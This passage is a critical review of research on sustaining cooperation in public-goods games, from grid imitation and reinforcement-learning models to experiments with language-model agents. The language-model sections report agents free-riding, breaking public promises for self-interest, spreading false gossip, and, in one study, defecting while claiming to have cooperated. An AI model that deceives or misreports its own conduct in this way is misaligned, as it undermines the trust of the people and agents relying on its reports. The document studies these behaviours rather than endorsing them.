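Two designs are common. In an imitation model, members follow simple strategies, such as always contributing. From time to time a member compares earnings with a neighbour and tends to copy the neighbour's strategy if the neighbour earned more. In a reinforcement-learning model, each agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The same game can turn out differently in the two designs because imitators respond to what others earn,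 while learning agents usually respond only to their own rewards.

### Why copying helps contributors

Most imitation models place members on a grid where everyone has four neighbours. Each member organises a pool for themselves and their neighbours, so everyone takes part in five pools. A contributor puts one unit into each. Each pool multiplies its contents by r and divides the result equally among its five members, so m is r/5 and there is a dilemma when r is between 1 and 5.

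Suppose r is 3 and a straight border separates a large block of contributors from a large block of free-riders.

| Member | Earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Contributor deep inside the block | 10.0 |
| Contributor on the border | 5.8 |
| Free-rider on the border | 4.2 |
| Free-rider far from any contributor | 0 |

The contributor on the border earns more than the free-rider opposite, because three of the contributor's four neighbours also contribute. Free-riders who compare earnings will therefore tend to copy the contributors, and the block will grow. Yet the border contributor could earn 7.8 by free-riding, because it would save five units and lose only three in returns. Imitators miss this because they consider only what their neighbours already earn, but a learning agent that experiments would find it quickly.

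### Reputation that spreads between neighbours

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation*, gave each of 2,500 members on a grid a reputation from 0 to 100. In the main simulations, each round's reputation is the average of the member's own previous reputation and that of the neighbours, plus 5 points for contributing or minus 5 for free-riding. A contributor among free-riders therefore has a lower reputation than the same member would have among contributors.

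Members are more likely to compare themselves with neighbours who have higher reputations, and pools return more when their organisers have higher reputations. If the base multiplier and the strength of the organiser's effect are both 2, a pool returns twice its contents when its organiser has a reputation of 0 and four times its contents when the organiser has a reputation of 100.

When both effects were weak and the base multiplier was 2, free-riding took over completely. With both at full strength, contributions still collapsed at first, but a few compact blocks of contributors survived and then spread across the grid. The same happened on a network with some long-distance links, although the blocks took longer to form.

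When He and colleagues removed the extra return, everyone free-rode, even though members still preferred to copy respected neighbours. With the extra return, a member who contributes to a fully respected organiser's pool loses 0.2 units net instead of 0.6. If the effect's strength exceeds 3, the multiplier in such a pool exceeds 5 and members gain by contributing. The simulations in which average reputation came close to 100 used a strength of about 5, so they provide little evidence about groups that still face a dilemma.

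A respected organiser may well attract better partners, which is how the researchers justify the assumption. But the model adds the extra output without giving it a source, and a real group that starts keeping records can't assume its pool will become twice as productive.

The spread of reputation between neighbours, the model's main novelty, seems to have made cooperation harder. Contributing became established more easily when a member's reputation depended more on their own history and less on their neighbours' reputations. When neighbours' reputations counted heavily, contributors could recover only if a member's own conduct had a larger effect on that member's reputation.

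### Paying members by score

A group can also reward good records out of what it already produces. In *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), each pool shares one part of its return equally and divides the rest according to scores from the members' neighbours. The score-based part resembles a loyalty bonus taken out of the pool's return, but it depends only on the current round. Members also build up a lasting reputation from their scores, which makes others more likely to copy them.

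Contributors survived only when the multiplier exceeded about 3.4 if the pools shared the whole return equally. If the pools shared 60 per cent equally and distributed 40 per cent by score, contributors survived at multipliers from about 2.0.

A short calculation explains most of this improvement. If the other four members of Ann's pool contribute and she does not, the pool returns 4r. Ann has the lowest score and gets none of the performance pay, so with 60 per cent shared equally she receives 0.48r. If she contributed and all scores were equal, she would receive r − 1. Contributing is therefore the selfish choice once r exceeds 1.92, which is almost exactly where contribution appeared in the simulations. Under equal sharing, r would have to exceed 5. Performance pay works here because it largely removes the dilemma for anyone whose partners contribute.

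The size of the performance share had a large effect. At r = 3, contributors died out when pools shared 95 per cent equally. When pools shared 75 per cent equally, contributors took over most of the grid, with a few free-riders persisting inside the blocks.

The scoring rule has two weaknesses. A neighbour's rating of a contributor equals the share of contributors in that neighbour's own group, so the rating partly depends on where the contributor lives. The lowest scorer in a pool gets no performance pay, even if all five members contributed. Someone who contributes everything but lives next to free-riders can therefore lose the whole performance share to contributors with more cooperative neighbours.

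The other weakness is in how members compare earnings. Li and colleagues multiply a member's earnings by a factor that rises with reputation. Isolated contributors often have negative earnings, and a larger factor makes a loss look worse. A good reputation can therefore make contributors less attractive to copy when they most need others to join them.

A formula also assigns the ratings, so rating takes no effort and nobody can use it to favour a friend or take revenge on a rival. In a workplace, people would have to do the appraising, which would bring back second-order free-riding.

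### Loyal partners and quick exits

Agents on these grids cannot leave a bad neighbour. Other modellers let agents leave, but disagree about whether staying loyal helps. Leung and colleagues accept that partner choice can promote cooperation, and cite a 2009 model by Sven Van Segbroeck and co-authors among simulations in which it does. They object that earlier modellers usually wrote the rule for leaving in advance, and they wanted to know which rule agents would learn by themselves.

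Leung and colleagues combined both designs in one model. A thousand agents, with 30 partners each on average, play two-person dilemmas. They copy cooperation or defection from successful partners, but learn by reinforcement whether to keep or cut a link. The researchers sorted the learned behavior into four rules: always stay, leave only defectors, leave only cooperators, and always leave. Leaving only defectors became dominant. When agents could change links fast enough relative to copying, those that always stayed disappeared and all agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Full cooperation took longer when agents had more partners, and when they had to learn the rule instead of having it imposed by the researchers.

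The reward for changing links explains much of this. In the hardest version of the game, two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and a defector who exploits a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1. If either partner cuts the link, one of them, chosen at random, gets a new partner from the population and the other earns 0 for that step. Let p be the share of cooperators.

| Agent and partner | Reward for staying | Average reward for leaving |
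|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with a defector | −1 | p − 0.5 |
| Cooperator with a cooperator | 1 | p − 0.5 |
| Defector with a defector | 0 | p |
| Defector with a cooperator | 2 | p |

As long as some agents cooperate, every agent earns the most by leaving defectors and staying with cooperators, so the agents only have to discover this rule. But when cooperators are rare, two defectors gain almost nothing by leaving each other. Some of the loyalty that agents must "unlearn" may therefore be indifference between equally bad partners rather than attachment.

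Leaving also carries no penalty in this model. If defectors can leave without penalty too, they can exploit one partner after another. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies this problem in a large imitating population. Two partners follow a planned sequence of moves and start again from the beginning whenever their moves differ. Mutual cooperation earns 3 per round, mutual defection 1, and exploiting a cooperator 5.

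If the sequence begins with cooperation, a defector can earn 5 in every round by restarting each time. A stable sequence must therefore begin with mutual defection, which the researchers call a "hazing period". With one round of hazing, an exploiter averages (1 + 5)/2 = 3, the same as a cooperator earns in the long run. With two, the exploiter's average falls to 2.33, less than the cooperator's. In the four-member public-goods game, one round without contributions is also not enough, but two can be. The imitating populations often settled on longer hazing periods than necessary.

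Loyalty can be useful at the start of a relationship, because a relationship that has survived its hazing period is worth keeping. In separate work with learning agents, Russell, Leung and Turrini found that agents first learned to stay with a new partner whatever happened, and only in later rounds learned to leave defectors and stay with cooperators. Tolerating a poor start therefore has different effects from tolerating a later betrayal. A loyalty score that begins at zero resembles a hazing period, because newcomers contribute for some time before the bonus makes up for it.

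These results concern pairs of players. In a public-goods game, a member who leaves because of one free-rider also leaves the faithful contributors, and so loses more by leaving than a player does in any of these models.

### People and agents in Clean Up

Simulated agents rarely play the same game as people. Edward Hughes, Tina Zhu and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, using a video game called Clean Up. Five players move around a small map with an orchard and a river, earning points by collecting apples. Apples grow more slowly as the river fills with pollution, and eventually stop growing. Any player can clean the river, but has to leave the orchard to do so while the others keep collecting. Players therefore contribute time, and the value of that time depends on their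 skill.

The researchers recruited 120 people at University College London and split them into 24 groups. Each group played 14 rounds of about two minutes. In seven rounds, each player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the other seven, all of a player's companions had the same colour, and players saw only their own bar. Half of the groups started with each version. People received £15 plus half a penny per point.

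The researchers also trained 120 agents for each version and then tested them in groups of five. Each agent had its own neural network and 100 million steps of experience.

| Average per group and round | Identified | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| People: steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 |
| People: points | 1,227 | 982 |
| Agents: steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 |
| Agents: points | 604 | 339 |

Identification raised people's cleaning by 18 per cent and their points by 25 per cent. For agents, the increases were 41 and 78 per cent. The two sets of scores are not comparable, because people's rounds had twice as many steps and apples grew at different rates. The researchers write that anonymity destroys cooperation, but this is too strong for people, since anonymous human groups still did 85 per cent as much cleaning as identified ones.

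When all five members of a human group cleaned for at least 76 steps, they earned about 372 each from apples, and when none did, about 110. Dividing the group scores by five gives 245 points per person with identification and 196 without. If all these figures are on the same scale, identified groups achieved roughly half of the possible gain from 110 to 372, and anonymous groups roughly a third.

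Clean Up also differs from a linear pool in its incentives. Someone who cleaned while the other four did not earned about 150, more than the 110 that people earned when nobody cleaned. The first cleaner benefits because otherwise hardly any apples grow. When everyone else cleaned, a free-rider earned about 465, against 372 for a fifth cleaner. The temptation to free-ride therefore appears only after others have begun to contribute, and even a selfish group would do some cleaning. (Players chose for themselves how much to clean, so skill may explain part of these differences.)

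Both people and agents also took turns cleaning the river more often when they could recognise each other, and groups that took turns earned more. On a scale from 0, where the same member always cleans, to 1, where all five rotate, the agents scored 0.75 with identification and 0.56 without. Neither people nor agents coordinated by dividing the river into territories. The researchers suggest that taking turns is easier to learn than dividing territory, because apples soon become scarce after a cleaner returns to the orchard, which gives the others a cue to go and clean.

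Identification also made it easier to punish free-riders, because everyone had a colour and a visible record, and players could spend 4 points on a ticket that took 40 points from someone else. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of fearing a bad reputation from the effect of fearing a ticket. Players did report more concern about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.8 when they were anonymous.

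The simulations cannot show whether a good reputation benefits an agent, because the researchers built a concern for reputation into the agents' rewards. Besides its points, each agent received a penalty of about 2.7 per step for cleaning one unit less than the group average, and about 0.18 for cleaning one unit more. No agent had to earn others' help or avoid being refused it. In the anonymous version, the researchers added heavy noise to the information on others' cleaning, which made the comparison behind the penalty less accurate.

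The simulation shows that a dislike of lagging behind is enough to produce the human pattern, including the turn-taking, which nobody programmed. The researchers acknowledge that other motives might produce it too. The penalty for lagging behind is zero if nobody cleans, so agents still need some other reason to start.

### Reputation as income

Some modellers count reputation directly as part of what an agent earns. In *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol* (Xie and Szolnoki, 2025), agents on a grid learn from a reward equal to (1 − η) times their game payoff plus η times their reputation, where η is a weight between 0 and 1. Reputation runs from 1 to 10. A steady contributor's reputation approaches 10 and a steady free-rider's falls to 1, so contributing eventually earns an extra 9η per round whatever others do, a loyalty bonus that nobody has to fund.

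Another assumption, that contributors put more into a pool when it has more contributors, weakens the dilemma further. If all reputations are equal, each contributor puts in 1 unit when all five members contribute and 0.8 when only four do. If Ann joins four contributors, each member's share of the return rises from 0.64r to r, so she gets back more than she puts in once r exceeds about 2.8 instead of 5. Xie and Szolnoki report much more cooperation under their rules, but both assumptions would raise cooperation.

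Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, use a similar reward in a two-person dilemma and scale reputation so that a perfect one is worth as much as the highest possible game payoff. As one would expect, cooperation became almost complete when agents gave reputation a large weight. The more informative result is that cooperation rose when agents with worse reputations than their neighbours experimented more and those with better reputations experimented less. It fell when the researchers reversed this pattern. A contributor with a good reputation has more to lose from randomly failing to contribute, while a free-rider may discover by experimenting that contributing repairs a bad reputation.

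### Agents that learn whom to approve of

In all these models, the researchers decided which behaviour earns a good reputation. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025) let agents learn this themselves. They placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours and then rated them. Every agent had two neural networks, one for choosing whether to cooperate and one for rating. The rating network learned to give ratings that led neighbours to behave in ways that benefited the rater.

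Ratings also changed agents' rewards during training. An agent kept a fixed part of its game payoff and received the rest in proportion to its average rating. The researchers compared this method, called LR2, with versions that lacked ratings or used them only as information. Mutual cooperation gave an agent a payoff of 1 per partner, and mutual defection gave 0.

| Share of agents cooperating | Milder dilemma: exploiting pays 1.1, being exploited −0.1 | Harder dilemma: exploiting pays 1.3, being exploited −0.3 |
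|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ratings as information only | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Ratings also scale rewards (LR2) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Information alone sustained cooperation in the milder dilemma but not in the harder one. To see what scaling rewards adds, suppose that agents keep half of their payoff regardless of their rating, and the other half is multiplied by it. In one set of simulations, defectors ended with ratings below 0.1 and cooperators with about 0.75 or more. A defector with four cooperative neighbours and a rating of 0.1 then keeps 2.9 of 5.2 points, while a cooperator with a rating of 0.75 keeps 3.5 of 4. The cooperator now earns more, because a bad rating removes nearly half of the defector's income without reducing the rater's payoff. Raters can therefore punish defectors without the problem of second-order free-riding, which real groups usually can't arrange.

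Agents without ratings also did not benefit from living on a grid. Their cooperation stayed below 25 per cent even when there was no penalty for being exploited. Blocks of cooperators protect imitators, but the earlier example suggests that agents at the border who learn from their own rewards discover that defecting pays.

The raters formed private opinions, which can undermine indirect reciprocity when observers disagree. Ren and colleagues therefore added a penalty for rating a neighbour differently from other raters. Agents cooperated most when the penalty was modest. In the hardest setting in which the researchers tested the penalty, agents cooperated least when agreement mattered as much as their own rewards. Some pressure to agree seems useful, but raters also need to respond to what they have experienced.

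*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) criticises how LR2 scales rewards. If a cooperator meets a defector and loses 0.3, the loss grows with the cooperator's rating. The performance-pay model has the same flaw. The paper's method, COOPER, does not change the rewards. Ten agents meet in random pairs, and one can sacrifice some reward so that the other gains more. Each agent holds an opinion of every other agent, which it uses to decide whether to help. It updates these opinions from its network neighbours' opinions and its own last two encounters with a partner.

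The agents simultaneously learn how to form opinions and how to act on them. Song and colleagues describe this as learning entirely from the game's rewards, but they also train agents to hold opinions close to their neighbours' average, so the agents don't need to discover that agreement is useful.

With this training, agents reached high cooperation on several kinds of network, while agents with standard reinforcement learning and no reputations ended up defecting. Cooperation fell noticeably when the researchers removed gossip, and never emerged when they removed the agents' own experience. Gossip can only spread information about conduct that somebody has observed. The improvement was only moderate in a more complex game where agents collect coins on a small grid.

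The rules that emerged do not look much like the theoretical norms of standing, such as the "leading eight", which generally lead people to cooperate with someone who has just cooperated. When everyone was connected, the COOPER agents tended to defect on partners they had previously cooperated with and to cooperate with partners they had previously defected on. This looks more like alternating favours than judging character. This habit can sustain cooperation among agents who share it, but by itself it would do little to discourage a permanent free-rider.

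COOPER agents also learned to manage their reputations when the others followed fixed rules. One joined agents that normally defect but cooperate with anyone with a good enough reputation. It cooperated enough to earn that reputation, its favourable opinions of its partners spread through gossip, and the others began to cooperate among themselves. In a mixed population, the COOPER agent cooperated slightly less with agents that helped everyone, because it could exploit them, but it didn't defect on them completely, because that would have harmed its reputation with others.

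### Training on a loyalty bonus

These learning experiments tested reputation, while Coopetition-Gym includes the accumulated loyalty score. Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms on its 20 environments, five of which concern collective action. They used three types of reward and repeated each combination with seven random starting points.

The averages for these five look decisive.

| Policy | Average return | Share of the gap closed, measured in returns |
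|---|---|---|
| Nash reference | 78,840 | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 610,835 | 44% |
| Best learning algorithm | 1,272,300 | 98% |
| Upper bound | 1,295,480 | 100% |

One common learning algorithm finished below the Nash reference. This doesn't necessarily mean that its agents learned to free-ride, since Pant and Yu found that training broke down early for one family of algorithms in environments with many agents. If all agents play tit-for-tat, copying each other's last contribution, nobody raises their contribution, so contributions stay near their starting level.

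A single environment accounts for about 87 per cent of the best algorithm's average. An algorithm that matched the best one in that environment and earned nothing in the other four would still average about 1.1 million, well above tit-for-tat. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well an algorithm handles collective action. It would be fairer to rescale the returns in each environment, from the Nash return to the upper bound, before averaging them. Pant and Yu have published their training logs, and anyone who wants to rely on the averages should first use the logs to recompute them this way.

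High returns are also weak evidence that agents solved a free-rider problem, because the rewards may have removed it. The integrated reward, which the platform treats as standard, already counts partners' payoffs as part of an agent's own, and the loyalty term adds more of them. In the four-agent game, that term far exceeds the gain from free-riding, so an agent with almost any record does best by contributing the maximum. An algorithm can then come close to the upper bound by learning to contribute the maximum, without remembering who contributed, judging anyone or expecting anything in return.

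The three types of reward are private, integrated and cooperative. Comparing them shows how much it matters whether agents care about their partners' payoffs, but it does not isolate the effect of the loyalty bonus. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train the same algorithms with the loyalty term set to zero, changing nothing else. They could then add a bonus just large enough to outweigh the gain from free-riding.

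## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model can play a game from a written description, whereas reinforcement-learning agents need a lot of practice to learn one. Researchers put the rules and a summary of earlier rounds into a prompt. The model responds with a decision, such as how many tokens to contribute from 0 to 20, and usually a short justification. A program then calculates the payoffs and adds them to the next prompt. The model does not change between rounds, so its only information about earlier rounds is in the prompt. Researchers can therefore give agents reputations or remove them by adding or deleting lines about the other players.

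### Free-riding by reasoning models

Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents at a time, all running the same model, play for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose one of two groups, each with its own pool and a multiplier of 1.6. In one group, members could spend a token to add 1 token to another member's earnings or remove 3 from them. The other group had no rewards or punishment. The researchers compared four chat models with o1 and o3-mini, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering.

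Agents earned 40 tokens per round if nobody contributed and 52 if everybody contributed everything. (Both figures include 20 tokens for the second stage.)

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of the gap closed in contributions | Share of the gap closed in earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 94% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 74% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 72% | 48% |
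| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 69% | 67% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 63% | −25% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 55% | 12% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 46% | 31% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 46% | 29% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 27% | −1% |

The chat models never contributed 5 tokens or fewer, but o1-mini did so in 69 per cent of its decisions, and its groups eventually stopped contributing. The two kinds of model differed less clearly in earnings, because each punishment token reduced the group's earnings by 4 tokens. Llama's groups contributed the most, but GPT-4o's earned more because they hardly ever punished. With high reasoning, o3-mini's group earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished.

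Piedrahita and colleagues based the game on an experiment in which people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. Every model, by contrast, rewarded more often than it punished. The agents' labels changed every round, so they could respond to what another agent had just done but could not build personal reputations.

The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning come from one game each. The result for o1-mini is more robust, because the model kept free-riding when the researchers changed the payoffs. Raising the multiplier to 2.5 should give a player who weighs the long-run value of cooperation more reason to contribute, because with all seven agents in one pool it lowers the δ needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation from 0.56 to 0.30. But o1-mini's average contribution fell to 1.4 tokens in the single game with this multiplier.

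The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is less clear among newer models. Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected in single-round games, with or without reasoning, as did Qwen3-30B, a non-reasoning model. Only the much older GPT-4o often cooperated, though it still free-rode about 80 per cent of the time in the public-goods game. The researchers suspect this is because developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models. But they had also told every model to maximise its own points, and defecting does that in a single-round game.

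*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares eleven models with human data on repeated public-goods games. Eight models started with contributions close to those of people, but by the last round none was close. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three ended where they began, and only one contributed less, as human groups usually do. The option to punish raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 per cent of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human participants in experiments on this game.

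### Four ways to make cooperation pay

CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, uses four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a pricing game in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other, a trust game between an investor and a business partner, and a public-goods game with three members. In the public-goods game, each member has 1 unit to keep or contribute, and contributions are multiplied by 1.5. Members earn 1 each if nobody contributes and 1.5 each if everybody does.

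Two of its four mechanisms are repetition with the same players and reputation with new partners every round. One version of reputation shows only a partner's earlier games, and the other also shows the records of that partner's past opponents.

The other two mechanisms work even in a single round. In mediation, players can let a program choose for them, using rules that everyone knows in advance. Suppose the program contributes for everyone if all three members use it, and for nobody otherwise. A member who stays out then earns 1 instead of 1.5. In a contract, players agree to pay each other depending on what they do. Suppose each contributor collects 0.3 units from each of the other two members. Contributing costs Ann 0.5 and brings her 0.6 in payments, so she gains by contributing, whatever the others do. If everyone contributes, the payments cancel out. These payments resemble the loyalty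 bonus that members fund among themselves, but members receive them immediately, so the contract works at any δ.

Players have to design the mediator or contract themselves. Each model proposes one, the models vote, and they then play under the winning proposal.

By the theorem in the first section, players can reach cooperative payoffs in equilibrium under all four mechanisms, although repetition and reputation need a high enough δ and reputation also needs the fuller record. All the proofs use the threat of returning to the single-round Nash equilibrium, which players also play if the group rejects the mediator or contract.

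### Threats that nobody would carry out

The theorem guarantees subgame-perfect equilibria, in which players would want to carry out their threats if someone deviated. A Nash equilibrium does not require this, because nobody has to carry out a threat if nobody deviates. For the shorter record, Tewolde and colleagues prove the result only for Nash equilibria. The same limit applies to repetition and reputation when players see only the last few rounds, as they did in the experiments.

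The benchmark's prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose everyone cooperates except with partners who have a defection on their record. At δ = 0.8, nobody gains by defecting first, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

If Ben defects anyway and Ann meets him next, punishing him by defecting would spoil her own record, as with image scoring. She would earn 1 instead of 0 in that round but then lose 1 in each of the four more rounds she can expect, so she would rather let him exploit her. The threat to punish Ben is therefore not credible. The fuller record solves this problem by making the standing rule possible.

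### Which mechanisms worked

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They ran every possible mix of these models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. In repetition and reputation, players saw the last three rounds. (Each game in fact ran for 15 rounds, and the researchers gave later rounds less weight to match the δ of 0.8.)

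They also simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most. The last column of the table gives the result for the public-goods game.

| Mechanism | Share of the gap closed, all four games | Public-goods game | Public-goods game after users switch models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Repetition | 59% | 33% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | 17% | not calculated |
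| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | 10% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 88% | 100% |

The fuller record has the stronger theoretical guarantee but produced less cooperation. One problem was the first round, when nobody had a record. All models except the two versions of Gemini free-rode in 50 to 100 per cent of their first decisions in the public-goods game with reputations. Models then defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected, so bad starts were hard to repair. They also cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record.

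In extra tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when the game was less likely to continue (a lower δ), even though a good record is then worth less. The models therefore do not seem to have maintained good records for the sake of later payoffs.

Contracts worked best in the public-goods game partly because one good proposal was enough for the whole group. In 94 per cent of cases, a model's proposed contract would have made contributing at least as profitable as free-riding, whatever the others did. Mediation also requires every member to hand its decision to the mediator, which GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to do. Under mediation in this game, Claude and both versions of Gemini earned about 1.33 units each, but GPT-4o earned only 1.06.

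Contracts can also shift money between members. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 units under contracts, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.85, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Claude's results varied widely, but Tewolde and colleagues also observed that it could be too generous under contracts.

Cooperation becomes nearly perfect after users switch models because models that do badly become rarer and those that cooperate successfully with each other remain. No model learns anything in this simulation. The result is good evidence that cooperation can survive competition between these six models, but weak evidence that it would survive a new model designed to exploit them.

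### Reputations built from gossip

CoopEval's agents receive accurate records of past play. In two other systems, agents build reputations from what they tell each other.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents RepuNet, which puts 20 GPT-4o mini agents in a networked multi-agent system (MAS). Each agent keeps a file on itself and on every agent it has met or heard about. Each file contains a short description, such as that James puts his own interests first, and a score from −1 to 1. After each encounter, the agent rewrites its file on its partner, using the old file and what just happened. It can then gossip about the partner, and listeners update their own files. Agents also decide whether to keep or cut their link to the partner for future encounters.

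The researchers tested RepuNet in a prisoner's dilemma, an energy-saving programme modelled on the Californian power-cut experiment, and an investment game. They then removed parts of the system.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

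The figures are rates of cooperation, participation or successful investment over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs. Reputations made a large difference, but gossip added little once agents had them. With only 20 agents, most could probably learn enough from their own encounters. In the energy programme, about 90 per cent of the gossip was positive, so it gave few warnings about free-riders. Clusters of cooperators formed and agents with bad reputations became isolated, but none of these comparisons removes only link-cutting, so its contribution is unknown. Some agents also began with instructions to care about the group, so the results do not show that selfish agents would build such a system from scratch.

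Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, instructed every agent to care only about its own payoff. In their main game, a donor can pay 1 unit to give a recipient 5. Agents alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice, so nobody can repay a favour directly. Only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then posts a public message in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. A donor sees its own past games and the full log of messages. There is no score, so each agent decides for itself what the messages imply.

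If everyone helps as long as nobody has a bad reputation, a donor gives up 1 unit now and receives 5 in the next round, and the pattern repeats. Helping is therefore worthwhile when 5δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.2. The experiment used δ = 0.99 and compared agents with and without gossip.

| Model | Donors who helped, no gossip | Donors who helped, gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
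| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Gossip mattered far more here than in RepuNet because agents had no other way to learn about a new partner. When agents could send only a 1 or a 0 instead of a full message, cooperation fell sharply unless they had agreed which number was good. Even with that agreement, several models did worse than with full messages.

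Reasoning models responded to the value of future rounds (δ) as theory predicts. When δ was 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, o4-mini helped 1 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's reasoning model never did. GPT-4o Mini helped every time, although helping no longer increased its payoff. Some chat models also kept cooperating in games with a known last round, where most reasoning models defected. The results for o1-mini should therefore be read differently, because newer reasoning models free-ride when that raises their payoff but cooperate when a good reputation is valuable. The GPT-4o Mini result also weakens RepuNet's evidence, because the model is unusually willing to cooperate without an incentive.

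### False gossip

Gossip is useful only if agents tell the truth often enough. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium when every recipient reports honestly. However, in that equilibrium a recipient's payoff is the same whether it lies or tells the truth, so a small bribe or a grudge would be enough to make it lie.

Their proof also relies on a threat that isn't credible because, as with CoopEval's shorter record, a donor who refuses someone with a bad report gets a bad report too. The printed strategy is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. The standing rule would fix this, because the log is public and everyone can check whether the refused person already had a bad report.

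Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two attackers, because they compared the messages with their own experience and trusted the attackers less. When a single agent always defected but stayed silent, the others helped it less as its record of defection grew. An attacker that usually behaved well and lied only occasionally could be harder to catch. In another test, donors could report on their own conduct, and agents using weaker models sometimes defected and claimed to have cooperated.

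### Paying for contributions directly

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, make contributing profitable without any record of past conduct. In their system, MAC-SPGG, several language models work on one task in turn, such as a maths problem or a piece of code. Each sees either the previous model's answer or all the earlier ones, then writes its own. An evaluator scores the answers, and the score of the last one is the group's result. During training, each model receives

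reward = share of the group's result − own cost − penalty if the result misses a target + a × (own score / target) × group's result.

The first three parts form a threshold public-goods game, in which models may prefer to leave the work to others. The last part pays each model for the quality of its own answer, scaled by the constant a. If the group's result just meets the target, each extra point on a model's own score increases its payoff by a. When this payment is large enough, a selfish model does best by making an effort. Liang and colleagues prove that contributing is then the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, whereas repetition, reputation and gossip all leave universal free-riding as another equilibrium.

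The proof assumes that the cost of an answer rises ever faster with its quality, and that every answer has some value, since a language model always produces something. The second assumption rules out complete free-riding.

Each model acts only once, so a reputation would have no later round to affect. The incentive works like a loyalty bonus that depends only on the current contribution, and nobody has to fund it because the rewards are numbers in a training program. A company that trains all the models can use this incentive, but when agents from different companies meet, no one controls all their rewards. Contracts can serve the same purpose in that case, because the agents pay each other.

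Liang and colleagues report that their method outperforms single models and other methods of collaboration on tests of code, factual knowledge, maths and language understanding. These tests measure the quality of the final answers, not how much effort each model held back, so we cannot infer from them what share of the gap the incentive closed.

### Prompts, familiar games and short runs

The wording of a prompt can push a model towards cooperation or away from it. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a public-goods prompt that states that the group earns more when contributions are high and asks players to consider how their choice will affect later rounds. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) instructs players to maximise their own payout, and reports that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. This difference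 in prompts would make contributions in the two studies hard to compare even if the payoffs were identical.

Piedrahita and colleagues tested the effect of wording by describing the pool as a community project and the group with punishment as "accountable". Free-riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent of o1-mini's decisions, while Llama's contributions stayed at 94 per cent. Each result with the new wording comes from a single game, but the drop in free-riding is large given that the payoffs did not change.

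Prompts can also describe to the agents the mechanism that the researchers want to test. Zhu and colleagues remind donors that the recipient's message will stay on a permanent log and may affect how others treat them. Agents without gossip don't get this reminder, so part of the gain from gossip may come from the reminder rather than the messages.

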